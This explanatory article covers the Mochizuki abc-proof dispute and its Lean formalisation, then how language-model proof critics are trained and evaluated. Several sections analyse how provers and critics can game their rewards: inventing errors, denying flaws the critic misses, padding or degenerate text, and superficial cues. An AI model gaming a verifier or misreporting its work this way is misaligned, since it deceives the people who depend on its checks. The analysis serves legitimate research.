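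*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of the idea. Raising numbers to a power respects multiplication but not addition. Cubing turns 2 × 3 = 6 into 8 × 27 = 216, which is still true, but it turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 8 + 27 = 125, which is false. Mochizuki glues two copies of a number system together along such a power map, using only their multiplication. He then tries to reconstruct enough of the addition in one copy from data that both copies share.

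The reconstruction is meant to give an upper bound on a number's "height", which here means its logarithm. Raising the number to the power N multiplies its height h by N. If the reconstruction shows that the height barely changed, then Nh is at most h + C for some modest error C. Subtracting h and dividing by N − 1 gives h ≤ C/(N − 1), so the height cannot be large. In the real argument, h is the height of a curve built from a, b and c, and a strong enough bound on it implies the abc conjecture. Theorem 3.11 in the third paper describes the reconstruction, and the dispute is over how Corollary 3.12 derives the inequality from it.

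Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing Mochizuki's argument with him, and left convinced that there was no proof and that no small change would rescue the strategy. Their objection was about units of measurement. In the cubing example, the gluing matches 2 in one copy with 8 in the other, and the height of 8 is three times the height of 2, so comparing heights across the copies requires a conversion factor of 3. With that conversion, the inequality becomes 3h ≤ 3h + C, which is true but puts no bound on h. Scholze and Stix found that the same thing happens in the full theory once all the identifications are made consistent, because the error needed to absorb the conversion is too large to leave a useful bound.

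Mochizuki replied that they had refuted an argument he never made. He said that by treating the two copies as one, they had discarded the distinction his theory depends on, and so had arrived at nonsense. In his version, the copies stay separate, but both fit into a common container. He builds this container from the shared data, and it allows a small, controlled amount of blurring. The two heights are compared inside it. He regards the logic of this step as simple and thinks that people refuse to study the theory because they cannot believe anything so simple would work.

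Scholze was not persuaded that the blurring could help. In the comments to *Latest on abc*, he argued that it only replaces a number system with an identical copy, so a map that doesn't respect addition still won't. He was blunter in a 2020 comment, quoted under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, writing that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". Some of Mochizuki's defenders answered that Scholze did not know the field well enough. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, replying to one of them under *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, pointed out that Stix is an expert in that field.

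Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* and argues that the distinct copies Mochizuki needs exist, but that Mochizuki's papers provide no usable way to produce them. Joshi offers a theory to fill this gap, but neither Scholze nor Mochizuki accepts it.

Peer review and publication usually settle whether to believe a theorem, but here they changed almost nobody's mind. Yirka (2020) reported in *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* that Mochizuki found a journal for the proof in April 2020, after eight years. He was the journal's editor in chief, which is less damning than it looks because editors do publish in their own journals and can stay out of the review. But according to Scientific American, most number theorists still could not follow the proof, and the consensus was that it did not establish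 the conjecture.

### An attempt to settle it in Lean

Since the autumn of 2023, Project LANA has been trying to put the argument into a form that Lean can check. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) lists five core members, including Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led an earlier project to verify a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean, and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's who works with him on formalising IUT. The group therefore has unusually good access to both sides.

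Project LANA, which aims to verify Mochizuki's IUT theory by computer, got stuck where others had. Its interim report of July 2026 (Project LANA, 2026) describes two constructions that start from one object, called the q-pilot. One works with the object directly and the other sends it through Mochizuki's reconstruction. The proof needs the two to be compatible. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that the original papers treat the two resulting calculations as "tautologically equivalent" without making clear why, and the group has no proof that they are. The group accepts that there may be a genuine gap, or that its members may not understand the theory deeply enough, and it has suspended judgement on whether Mochizuki proved the abc conjecture.

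Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes more firmly that if nobody can justify the step except by calling it obvious, then the journal published a proof with a gap and its refereeing failed. This seems right as a judgement of the published papers, because a proof is supposed to contain its own reasons. But it doesn't establish that Scholze and Stix were right about everything. In passages that a reader, Wolfgang Keller, quotes under Woit's post, the LANA report agrees that their version of the argument cannot prove the abc conjecture, but maintains that Mochizuki's intended argument makes its comparison differently. On that reading, Scholze and Stix correctly found where the proof is incomplete but did not show that nobody could complete it.

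Mochizuki's own group is also writing Lean code, which he sees mainly as a way to communicate an argument he already considers correct. As of April 2026, the group had a skeleton of the last part of the disputed step and did not think it ready for release. Once released, the code may not settle much at first, because it starts from an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which Mochizuki acknowledges never appears in the original papers. Lean could confirm that the corollary follows from this result, but the disagreement would then be about whether the result is true. Only a formal proof that starts from accepted mathematics would end the argument. Mochizuki describes that as five stages of work, and the current code is the beginning of the first.

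Lean is also better suited to vindicating Mochizuki than to refuting him. A complete formal proof would show that he was right, but years of failure to produce one would show only that nobody had managed it, unless someone also proved that a statement he relies on is false. More reading time would not necessarily help, since Scholze, Stix and the LANA members have all spent a great deal of time on the step. Mathematicians still lack an agreed account of what the step means, and a proof assistant needs one before it can check anything.

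### Signs that a proof is right

Mathematicians trust proofs from familiar authors and journals, a habit that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) also describes. They look for other signs that a proof is right too, and some of these are still useful when a machine has written the proof.

An author's record matters a great deal. Mochizuki had proved an important conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's in the 1990s. Without that, few people would have spent a month on his papers, let alone years, but his record could not settle whether the corollary followed. A model can have a record too, and in one way a better one, because experts can grade hundreds of its proofs and calculate how often it is right. But that rate may not hold for the next version of the model or for a different field. A person who publishes a false theorem also suffers consequences that a model does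 not. When OpenAI retracted three of the 722 papers mentioned earlier because of a sign error, it left the other 719 up.

A proof's presentation is now close to useless for judging whether it is correct. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a half-serious list of signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong. Some were superficial, such as not using the standard typesetting software or not citing earlier work, and any current model avoids them. Others were about the mathematics, such as a method that would also prove something known to be false, and these apply equally to proofs by machines and by people.

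Mathematicians can also question the author. Scholze and Stix learned more from a week in Kyoto than from the papers. If an author cannot explain a step in person, that is evidence against the step. A model is more available for questions than a busy or reclusive author, but it may answer just as fluently when it has no good answer. Its explanation is useful if it gives the reader an argument to check, but its confidence is only weak evidence that the step is correct.

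A proof is more convincing when other people can reconstruct it for themselves. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, was terse and left a lot out, but within about three years several teams had written full accounts. No one outside a fairly small circle around Mochizuki has done this for his claimed proof of the abc conjecture. A human reconstruction is equally good evidence for a machine's proof, provided that someone can follow the proof well enough to attempt one. A second proof by the same model, or by one with similar training, is weaker evidence because it may repeat the first one's mistake. The classification of finite simple groups came close to outliving the people who understood it, but a long machine-written proof may never have been understood by anyone.

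The sign that depends least on the author is agreement with what mathematicians already know. Shortly after Mochizuki posted his papers, Vesselin Dimitrov tested Theorem 1.10 of the fourth one. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* reproduces his note, which gives infinitely many counterexamples if two standard conjectures hold. One of the two follows from the abc conjecture itself, so anyone who believed the proof could hardly object to assuming it. Dimitrov found this serious error by looking at what the theorem implied, without first mastering the hundreds of pages of new theory behind it, and Mochizuki revised the theorem. The same test works on a machine's theorem, however strange the proof, as long as somebody can check the theorem's consequences. But Mochizuki's revised version passed the test, and the dispute over Corollary 3.12 came later.

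## How is a learned proof critic trained?

To train a critic, developers need proofs whose correctness they already know and a rule for rewarding good judgements of them. The founding example is DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao and colleagues, November 2025). In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) knew of no public work that had trained a model to write proofs using a language model's verdicts as the reward. Shao and colleagues did this and published their reward formulas, which later teams have copied and altered.

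### Learning to score like an expert

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and problems since 2010 that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model with no special training in theorem proving wrote the proofs. It tended to write short, faulty arguments, so the team made it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then marked a random sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, using the scheme described earlier. Under that scheme, a proof that cites a result from a paper without also proving it cannot score 1, which makes sense for contests but would fail almost any research paper.

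If the experts gave a proof a score of s and the critic gives it s′, the critic earns

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

The critic earns 1 for the right score, 0.5 for a score that is off by half a point, and 0 for calling a worthless proof perfect or ignoring the required format. This makes 0.5 a safe guess. If the critic thinks a proof is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1, with even a small chance of 0.5, then answering 0.5 earns the most on average.

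### Rewarding real objections

The formula compares only the scores, so a critic could earn the full reward by giving a faulty proof the right score and inventing the errors. Shao and colleagues noticed this flaw in their first design. For example, Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem deserves a 0 because his two colour swaps can interfere with each other. A critic that gave it a 0 on the false ground that some maps have no region with five or fewer neighbours would still earn the full reward. Such a critic would be little help to an author, and a prover that tried to fix the invented errors would waste its effort.

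Their answer was meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. Experts marked a set of the critic's analyses, and the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those marks. An analysis gets 0 if every error it reports is imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. If all the reported errors are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly worded or its score does not fit the errors. The critic's reward then becomes

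R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Because the terms multiply, a correct score that rests entirely on invented errors now earns nothing.

After this change, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, while the critic's own scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the critic had just been trained to raise this quality score, some of the gain may come from learning which objections the meta-verifier accepts.

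Meta-verification also does nothing about missed errors. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no errors, even when the proof has obvious ones. Only the score term penalises a missed error, sometimes only weakly. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the critic suspects a mistake but cannot find it. Passing the proof with a score of 1 earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Guessing the right score and making up a reason earns 1 × 0 = 0. So when the critic suspects a small error it cannot find, the reward favours passing the proof over giving it the right score.

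In 2026, Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier an expert's written analysis of each proof so that it could penalize a critic for missing an error the expert had found. The experts read each proof to the end, because a machine-written proof often contains a harmless slip before the mistake that invalidates it. Given the expert's notes, an off-the-shelf model agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. However, the method required about 2,000 expert analyses and works only on proofs whose errors an expert can find.

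### How the critic trains the prover

Once the critic works, its score for a proof becomes the prover's reward. Shao and colleagues found that this was not enough for hard problems, where a prover has to find and fix its own mistakes. When they prompted the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the critic could easily find flaws.

They therefore trained the prover to follow each proof with a self-assessment in the same format as the critic's reports. If the critic gives the proof a score of s and the prover gives itself s′, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

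R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

where R_meta now measures whether the errors in the self-assessment are real. Suppose the proof is wrong and the critic gives it 0. If the prover admits this, scoring itself 0 and describing the real flaw, it earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it denies the flaw and scores itself 1, it earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 × 1 = 0. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

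| Critic's score for the proof | Reward if the prover's self-assessment agrees | Reward if the prover claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Because the proof has the larger weight, admitting that a proof is worthless is not an easy way to earn reward. With equal weights, the admission would earn 0.5, as much as overclaiming for a half-correct proof. With the actual weights, it earns less than half as much.

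Training on relative scores magnifies even a reward as small as 0.24. If all eight attempts at a problem fail and two of them admit it, those two receive a relative score of +1.73, the same as two correct proofs would receive among six failures. The prover can learn only to admit failure on problems that are too hard for it to solve.

This kind of honesty means agreeing with the critic, though. If the critic passes a wrong proof, a prover that admits the flaw earns 0.76 and one that denies it earns 1. Let p be the chance that the critic catches the flaw and scores the proof 0, and 1 − p the chance that it scores the proof 1. Admission then pays better on average only if

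0.24p + 0.76(1 − p) > 1 − p,

which simplifies to p > 1/2. Changing the weights would alter the size of the advantage but not this threshold. The reward favours admitting the flaws that the critic usually catches and denying the rest. The prover's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", which is true only of flaws that the critic finds.

### Labels without people

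As a prover improves, its mistakes become harder to see and experts take longer to mark its proofs. Shao and colleagues began by having the critic suggest possible errors to the experts. They noticed that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, which is exactly the meta-verifier's job, so they automated the marking:

1. The critic analyses a new proof n times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports an error m times. The analysis stands if a majority of these checks confirm it.
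3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported error holds up in any analysis, the proof receives a 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't report the rate of agreement.

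The procedure works well for errors that the critic finds occasionally. If one analysis in ten catches a flaw, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 1 in 850. But if the critic never notices a certain kind of flaw, a proof whose only flaw is of that kind gets a score of 1 however many analyses are run. The next critic then trains on that proof as an example of a correct one, which makes the blind spot harder to remove. The meta-verifier cannot help, since it has no reported error to check.

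The prover is also unlikely to notice such a flaw. In each round, the team trained the critic first and then used it as the starting point for the prover. From the second round on, the new critic started from a model that could both write and critique proofs. Reusing models this way saves a great deal of training, but it means the prover and the critic probably overlook many of the same things.

### Results, and who graded them

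Shao and colleagues used experts for some of their tests and their own critic for others.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025, 6 problems | 5 solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | 4 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, 12 problems | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal model on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
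| In-house contest problems, 91 problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's critic |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Scores rose as the prover revised its proofs | DeepSeek's critic |

The expert-graded results are strong evidence that the method works, although the three contests have only 24 problems in total. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates, and the best human score that year was 90. The results also support the critic, because the proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 of its checks. Where the prover failed, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof.

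The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's prover was trained to satisfy this critic or earlier versions of it and the other two models were not. Even if all three wrote equally good proofs, DeepSeek's would probably have scored higher.

### Later systems

The method spread quickly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a general-purpose model that used it to reach the gold-medal thresholds of the 2025 IMO and China Mathematical Olympiad. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the same cycle of writing, checking and revising to a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2.

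The best-tested successor is an NVIDIA system that officially entered the 2026 IMO. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that the official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. The team made two specialist models from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They trained one with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in at least one of four attempts, but not all four. The reward largely followed DeepSeek's but left out the self-assessment term. Self-assessment therefore isn't essential to a gold-medal system, at least when separate critics examine every proof.

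Moshkov and colleagues trained the other specialist by imitation. They had a newer DeepSeek model write 414,890 examples, about 70% of them critiques of proofs or checks on critiques, and trained the specialist to produce similar text. Imitation is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the specialist may also pick up the DeepSeek model's oversights.

The two specialists served as critics during the contest, and their scores implied a total of about 32 points. Three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) later graded the proofs as a jury and arrived at nearly the same total. The two points above the official score came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the specialists and the jury both gave credit to proofs that the official graders marked 1 out of 7. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that model-based critics probably share a blind spot. The jury models come from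 three different companies, so a common starting point like DeepSeek's cannot fully explain it.

### Other sources of labels

Other teams have looked for ways to label proofs with less expert time. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; also circulated as *Proof-RM*) argues that the main shortage is of varied proofs, especially wrong ones. Textbooks and contest archives supply correct solutions but few realistic mistakes. The team used four models to rewrite official solutions, write new proofs, and fill in key steps the team had deleted. The last method was especially useful because it produced subtle gaps in otherwise sound arguments, much like human errors.

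To label the proofs, Yang and colleagues collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They sorted these into batches by problem source, writing method and author model, and had people check a sample from each batch. To pass, a batch's labels had to match the human verdicts at least 75% of the time in the first round of checks, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. Only 18 of 30 batches passed, so models' unanimous verdicts can still be wrong too often to trust. In the accepted batches, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. The team got 20,904 training examples from less than 100 hours of human work, compared with the at least 1,200 hours needed to mark every proof by hand.

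Yang and colleagues gave the critic a binary reward, which it earned if its final verdict on a proof ("correct" or "incorrect") matched the label. A critic that guesses at random is right about half the time, so early training rewarded a lot of bad reasoning, which caused two problems. The first concerned length. Under a common weighting, every answer has the same total influence on training, so each word of a 500-word answer counts ten times as much as each word of a 5,000-word one. Untrained critics tend to accept proofs in a few words and need many more to explain a rejection, so training reinforced quick acceptance. Giving every word equal weight encouraged padding. Yang and colleagues settled on a mixture of the two weightings.

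The second problem was that a garbled, repetitive analysis still earned the reward if it happened to end in the right verdict. Once the critic began writing this way, it could degenerate within 5 to 10 training steps. The team added another model to detect such text and cancel its reward. This check is much weaker than meta-verification because it tests whether the analysis reads normally, not whether its objections are true.

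After training, the largest ProofVerifier model correctly judged 82.4% of the team's own test proofs, up from 72.5%. People had labelled all 238 of these proofs, including ones on which the models had disagreed. Including disputed proofs matters because a critic is most useful on them and the training set contained none.

*LeanPRM* describes a way to label proof steps using Lean. A model writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Steps before the first one Lean rejects count as correct, and the rejected step and all later steps count as incorrect. This method produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human marking. The critic trains only on the prose.

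A Lean step can fail even when the mathematics is sound. The team had another model separate mathematical errors from programming errors and removed the programming errors. In a later check of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical errors, an AI judge still found 26 of 60 steps to be sound. Lean's labels therefore tend to err by marking a good step wrong because the model wrote bad code, whereas DeepSeek's automatic procedure can mark a wrong proof correct because the flaw goes undetected. Lean's mistakes may make a critic too strict, but they are less likely to teach it to accept bad arguments.

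The LeanPRM reward also prevents a critic from giving every step the same label. When a proof contains an error, most of the reward depends on the share of correct steps the critic accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it rejects. If the proof has both kinds of step, accepting or rejecting all of them makes this product zero. The trained critic labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on human labels of short solutions to mathematics problems. Training the model to solve problems instead left it at 48.3%, almost exactly its score before training. At least in a model of this size, finding answers and checking proofs seem to be separate skills.

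### Using a critic that is already strong

A team can also skip the training and use an existing model as the critic. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this in *QED-Nano* to train a small prover with 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, giving points for particular steps and listing mistakes that should lose marks. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. With such a scheme, an off-the-shelf model with 20 billion parameters graded nearly as well as one six times its size. But whoever writes the scheme has to know roughly how the proof should go, which rules out most open problems. A fixed scheme may also give too few points to a correct proof that takes an unexpected route.

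In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied when a language model makes a good reward model. Their problems have answers such as formulas and matrices, so the results may not carry over fully to proofs. They trained a 32-billion-parameter critic on answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model it would later reward, using labels from a still larger model. Critics gave less useful rewards when they were trained on another model's answers or were not much stronger than the model they judged.

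The first finding supports DeepSeek's practice of retraining the critic on the prover's newest work. The second is a problem for anyone building the strongest prover available, because no stronger model exists to judge it. Shao and colleagues tried to make up for this by having the critic check each proof many more times, which helps only if the critic can find the flaw at least some of the time.

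### Stricter or more discerning?

A critic can score better after training without understanding any more mathematics. If it accepted nearly every proof before training and most proofs in the test are wrong, simply rejecting more proofs will improve its score. Mahdavi and colleagues found that this was mostly what their critic had learned to do.

One critic is a model with 30 billion parameters, trained with a binary reward on about 3,000 proofs that people had marked correct or incorrect. It was then tested on contest proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions reached the right answer, so a critic that accepted them at random would be right 50% of the time. A solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake, so this is a good test of whether a critic notices mathematical errors. The table also includes the original model with stricter instructions.

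| Critic | Accepted proofs that were correct | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right answer | Right-answer solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 99.96% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| After training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Before training, stricter instructions | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Training more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were correct. But on the numerical problems, the critic accepted far fewer solutions and was hardly better at choosing which ones to accept. The rise from 60.4% to 62.6% is within normal variation between runs. Stricter instructions produced almost the same results without training. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the critic had learned to recognise signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, and had adjusted how readily it accepts.

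The training data also made it easy for a critic to learn cues unrelated to whether a proof is correct. In the matching test set, a rule that accepted a proof only if it contained a line of three dashes and its problem did not contain the word "triangle" was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because the models wrote many bad geometry proofs and OpenAI's stronger models often separated sections with dashes. A critic that learned these cues would look competent until it was tested on proofs by a different model, which is a good reason for ProofVerifier's mixture of authors and styles.

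This result came from one fairly small model and a small training set, and Mahdavi and colleagues expect harder proofs and longer training to help. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern at first. Before training, their critic accepted 76.1% of correct proofs and rejected 51.6% of wrong ones. Training with a binary reward changed these figures to 65.5% and 67.3%, so the critic mostly became stricter. Rewarding sound reasons as well raised the rejection rate for wrong proofs to 72.1% without lowering the acceptance rate for correct ones. This improvement is real but small, amounting to a handful of the 94 proofs in the test.

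Changing the training data made a bigger difference. The proofs Kong and colleagues had sent to experts were hard cases and mostly wrong, so training on more of them made the critic too ready to reject proofs. The team then had models repair some of the wrong proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples. The critic had to tell flawed proofs from corrected versions of the same arguments, so style was little help. After this training, it accepted 81.4% of correct proofs and rejected 77.0% of wrong ones. Both rates were higher than the untrained model's, which stricter grading alone could not achieve.

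## How well do critics grade proofs that were not written to please them?

The easiest test for a critic is a fixed set of proofs that experts have already graded. Nobody trained the provers on the critic's scores, so the critic probably grades these proofs better than it would grade proofs from a prover trained to raise its scores. Critics come close to experts at marking contest proofs pass or fail, but they do much worse at assigning partial credit and at grading more advanced mathematics.

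### Pass or fail

Experts disagree with each other, which limits how well any critic can score. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or nearly qualified for it graded 5,062 machine-written proofs of contest problems as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs received two grades, which matched 90.4% of the time. If each grader errs independently with probability p, two graders agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so 90.4% agreement implies a p of about 5%. The true error rate may be higher, because most disagreements arose when one grader overlooked an error. An error that one expert overlooks is probably hard for the next one too, and if both miss it, their grades match but are wrong.

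On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time in a single attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote of five attempts. Two experts agree with each other about as often. But only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a critic that rejected everything would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that the labels are too noisy to test the strongest critics, since a critic that disagrees with a label may be right.

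Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge their own and each other's proofs, and three of the four were least accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and did better on the proofs of each of the other three models. This is a bad sign for any system in which one model both writes and checks proofs.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, IMO-GradingBench. It has 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, which experts marked from 0 to 7. The critic has to sort them into four groups of roughly equal size: correct (7), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of only 50% for Gemini Deep Think, which had reached the gold-medal standard in the 2025 olympiad. Guessing would give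 25%. The 50% is not as bad as it looks next to 90%, because a critic that misses one small slip and calls an almost correct proof correct gets no credit on this test, while a pass-or-fail test might count that answer as right.

### Planted errors and partial credit

The most detailed study of partial credit is *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors by hand, choosing each one to lose particular points in the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions, and two annotators checked their grades. The errors include 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 slips in calculation and 6 incomplete justifications. Planting errors let the researchers control what was wrong and how serious it was, but each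 error sits inside an otherwise polished solution, and a model's own mistakes may not look like that.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of the Cohen's kappa used for referees that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A disagreement between marks i and j counts as (i − j)²/49, so 6 against 7 costs 1/49 and 0 against 7 costs 1. Let D be the total disagreement between two graders and E the average total after randomly shuffling one grader's marks. Then

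kappa = 1 − D/E.

Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0 and four others 7. A critic that gives all eight a 7 matches the expert on half of them, but its kappa is 0 because shuffling its grades would not change its agreement with the expert. A critic that gives the bad proofs 0 and the good ones 6 also matches the expert on half, but its kappa is 0.98.

The two experts' marks agreed with a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark of each other on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Even with the official solution and marking scheme, no model reached a kappa of 0.70, which some educational testers treat as the minimum for automatic scoring. The best model reached about 0.66. With only 48 solutions, the gap between 0.66 and 0.76 could be partly due to chance, but most models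 were much further behind.

| Model | Kappa with solution and marking scheme | Kappa without them | Average error in marks, with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning) | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (better version) | 0.51 | 0.50 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 |
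| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | +3.1 |

These figures are averages over single attempts. Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts helped only slightly. In a more elaborate method, the model argues for each possible mark and then judges those arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.45 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at its previous best of 0.66.

Most models graded too generously when they had the official solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1.2 marks too high with it and 0.6 too low without it. One possible reason for the generous grading is that the faulty solutions are edited copies of correct ones, so a critic that compares a faulty solution with the official one finds that they match almost everywhere.

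### Grading without a model solution

New mathematics has no official solution, so results from grading without one matter more for research. In the USAMO study, the highest kappa without an official solution was 0.53. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that their best method cannot work without an official proof, because it judges every argument against one.

Without the marking scheme, a critic has to guess how many points to deduct for each omission, so some of the lost agreement has little to do with finding errors. Pass-or-fail grading doesn't require these deductions. Dekoninck and colleagues gave critics the official solutions for pass-or-fail grading and found no significant change. GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and o3 from 83.1% to 85.9%.

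Another possible explanation, which is less reassuring, is that the critic learned the official solutions in training, since contest problems and their solutions are all over the internet. It could then use a solution even when the prompt leaves it out. If so, a theorem that nobody has proved before would be harder to grade than either experiment suggests.

Other results show that a reference can help a critic a lot, especially when the critic can simply compare answers. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap critics do as well on pass or fail as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when all of them have a reference solution, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost. Earlier work had found cheap critics about 10% less accurate. Mahdavi and colleagues gave their critic a marking scheme before any training. On problems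 with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose from 60% to 92%. On proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose only from 23% to 24%.

### A right verdict for the wrong reason

AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026, goes beyond school contests with problems from textbooks, undergraduate exams, a university mathematics contest and doctoral qualifying exams at universities such as Stanford and Tsinghua. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first fatal error in each of the 888 proofs, if there was one, and any smaller errors before it. The team deliberately kept proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so the set is harder than a random sample.

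One of the problems is to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area A, the circle is the shortest. A model's proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a curve is the shortest. Then no small change that preserves the area can make it shorter.
2. By a standard calculation, such a curve must bend equally at every point.
3. A closed curve that bends equally at every point is a circle.
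4. A circle of area A has perimeter 2√(πA), so no curve enclosing that area is shorter.

The last step does not follow. The first three steps show that if there is a shortest curve, it is a circle, but not that one exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number. Every whole number above 1 is smaller than its own square, so none of them can be the largest, which leaves 1. A shortest curve does exist and the theorem is true, but a complete proof has to show that the curve exists.

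The proof also contains a harmless slip. It defines a direction as pointing to the right of the curve, then applies a formula meant for one pointing to the left. A critic that rejected the proof only for this slip would give the correct verdict without finding the real problem.

Kong and colleagues therefore also scored the critics' reasons, using the same meta-verifier they had used in training. A critic gets 1 for finding every error that matters, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones or adding minor false objections, 0.5 for the right verdict with poor reasons, and 0 for the wrong verdict. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs but scored 55.1% on them when its reasons counted. It averaged 0.75 on the wrong proofs it rejected, so it usually found something relevant, though often not everything.

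A balanced score, 2ab/(a + b), combines a critic's results on correct and wrong proofs, where a is the percentage of correct proofs it accepts and b is the percentage of wrong proofs it rejects. A critic that accepts everything gets 0, and one that is right 80% of the time on both kinds gets 80. GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 when only verdicts counted. When reasons counted too, the best model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 65.1.

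Kong and colleagues' own trained critic, using pessimistic verification over eight passes, scored 82.1 on the 94 proofs kept out of its training, against 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Most of that lead came from training, since a single pass already scored 79.1. The extra passes raised the rejection rate for wrong proofs by 8 percentage points and lowered the acceptance rate for correct ones by 2. The comparison favours the trained critic because its prompt includes a reference solution, which the researchers say they gave only to their own system. An open problem has no reference solution, so the 82.1 is not an estimate of how the critic would do on one.

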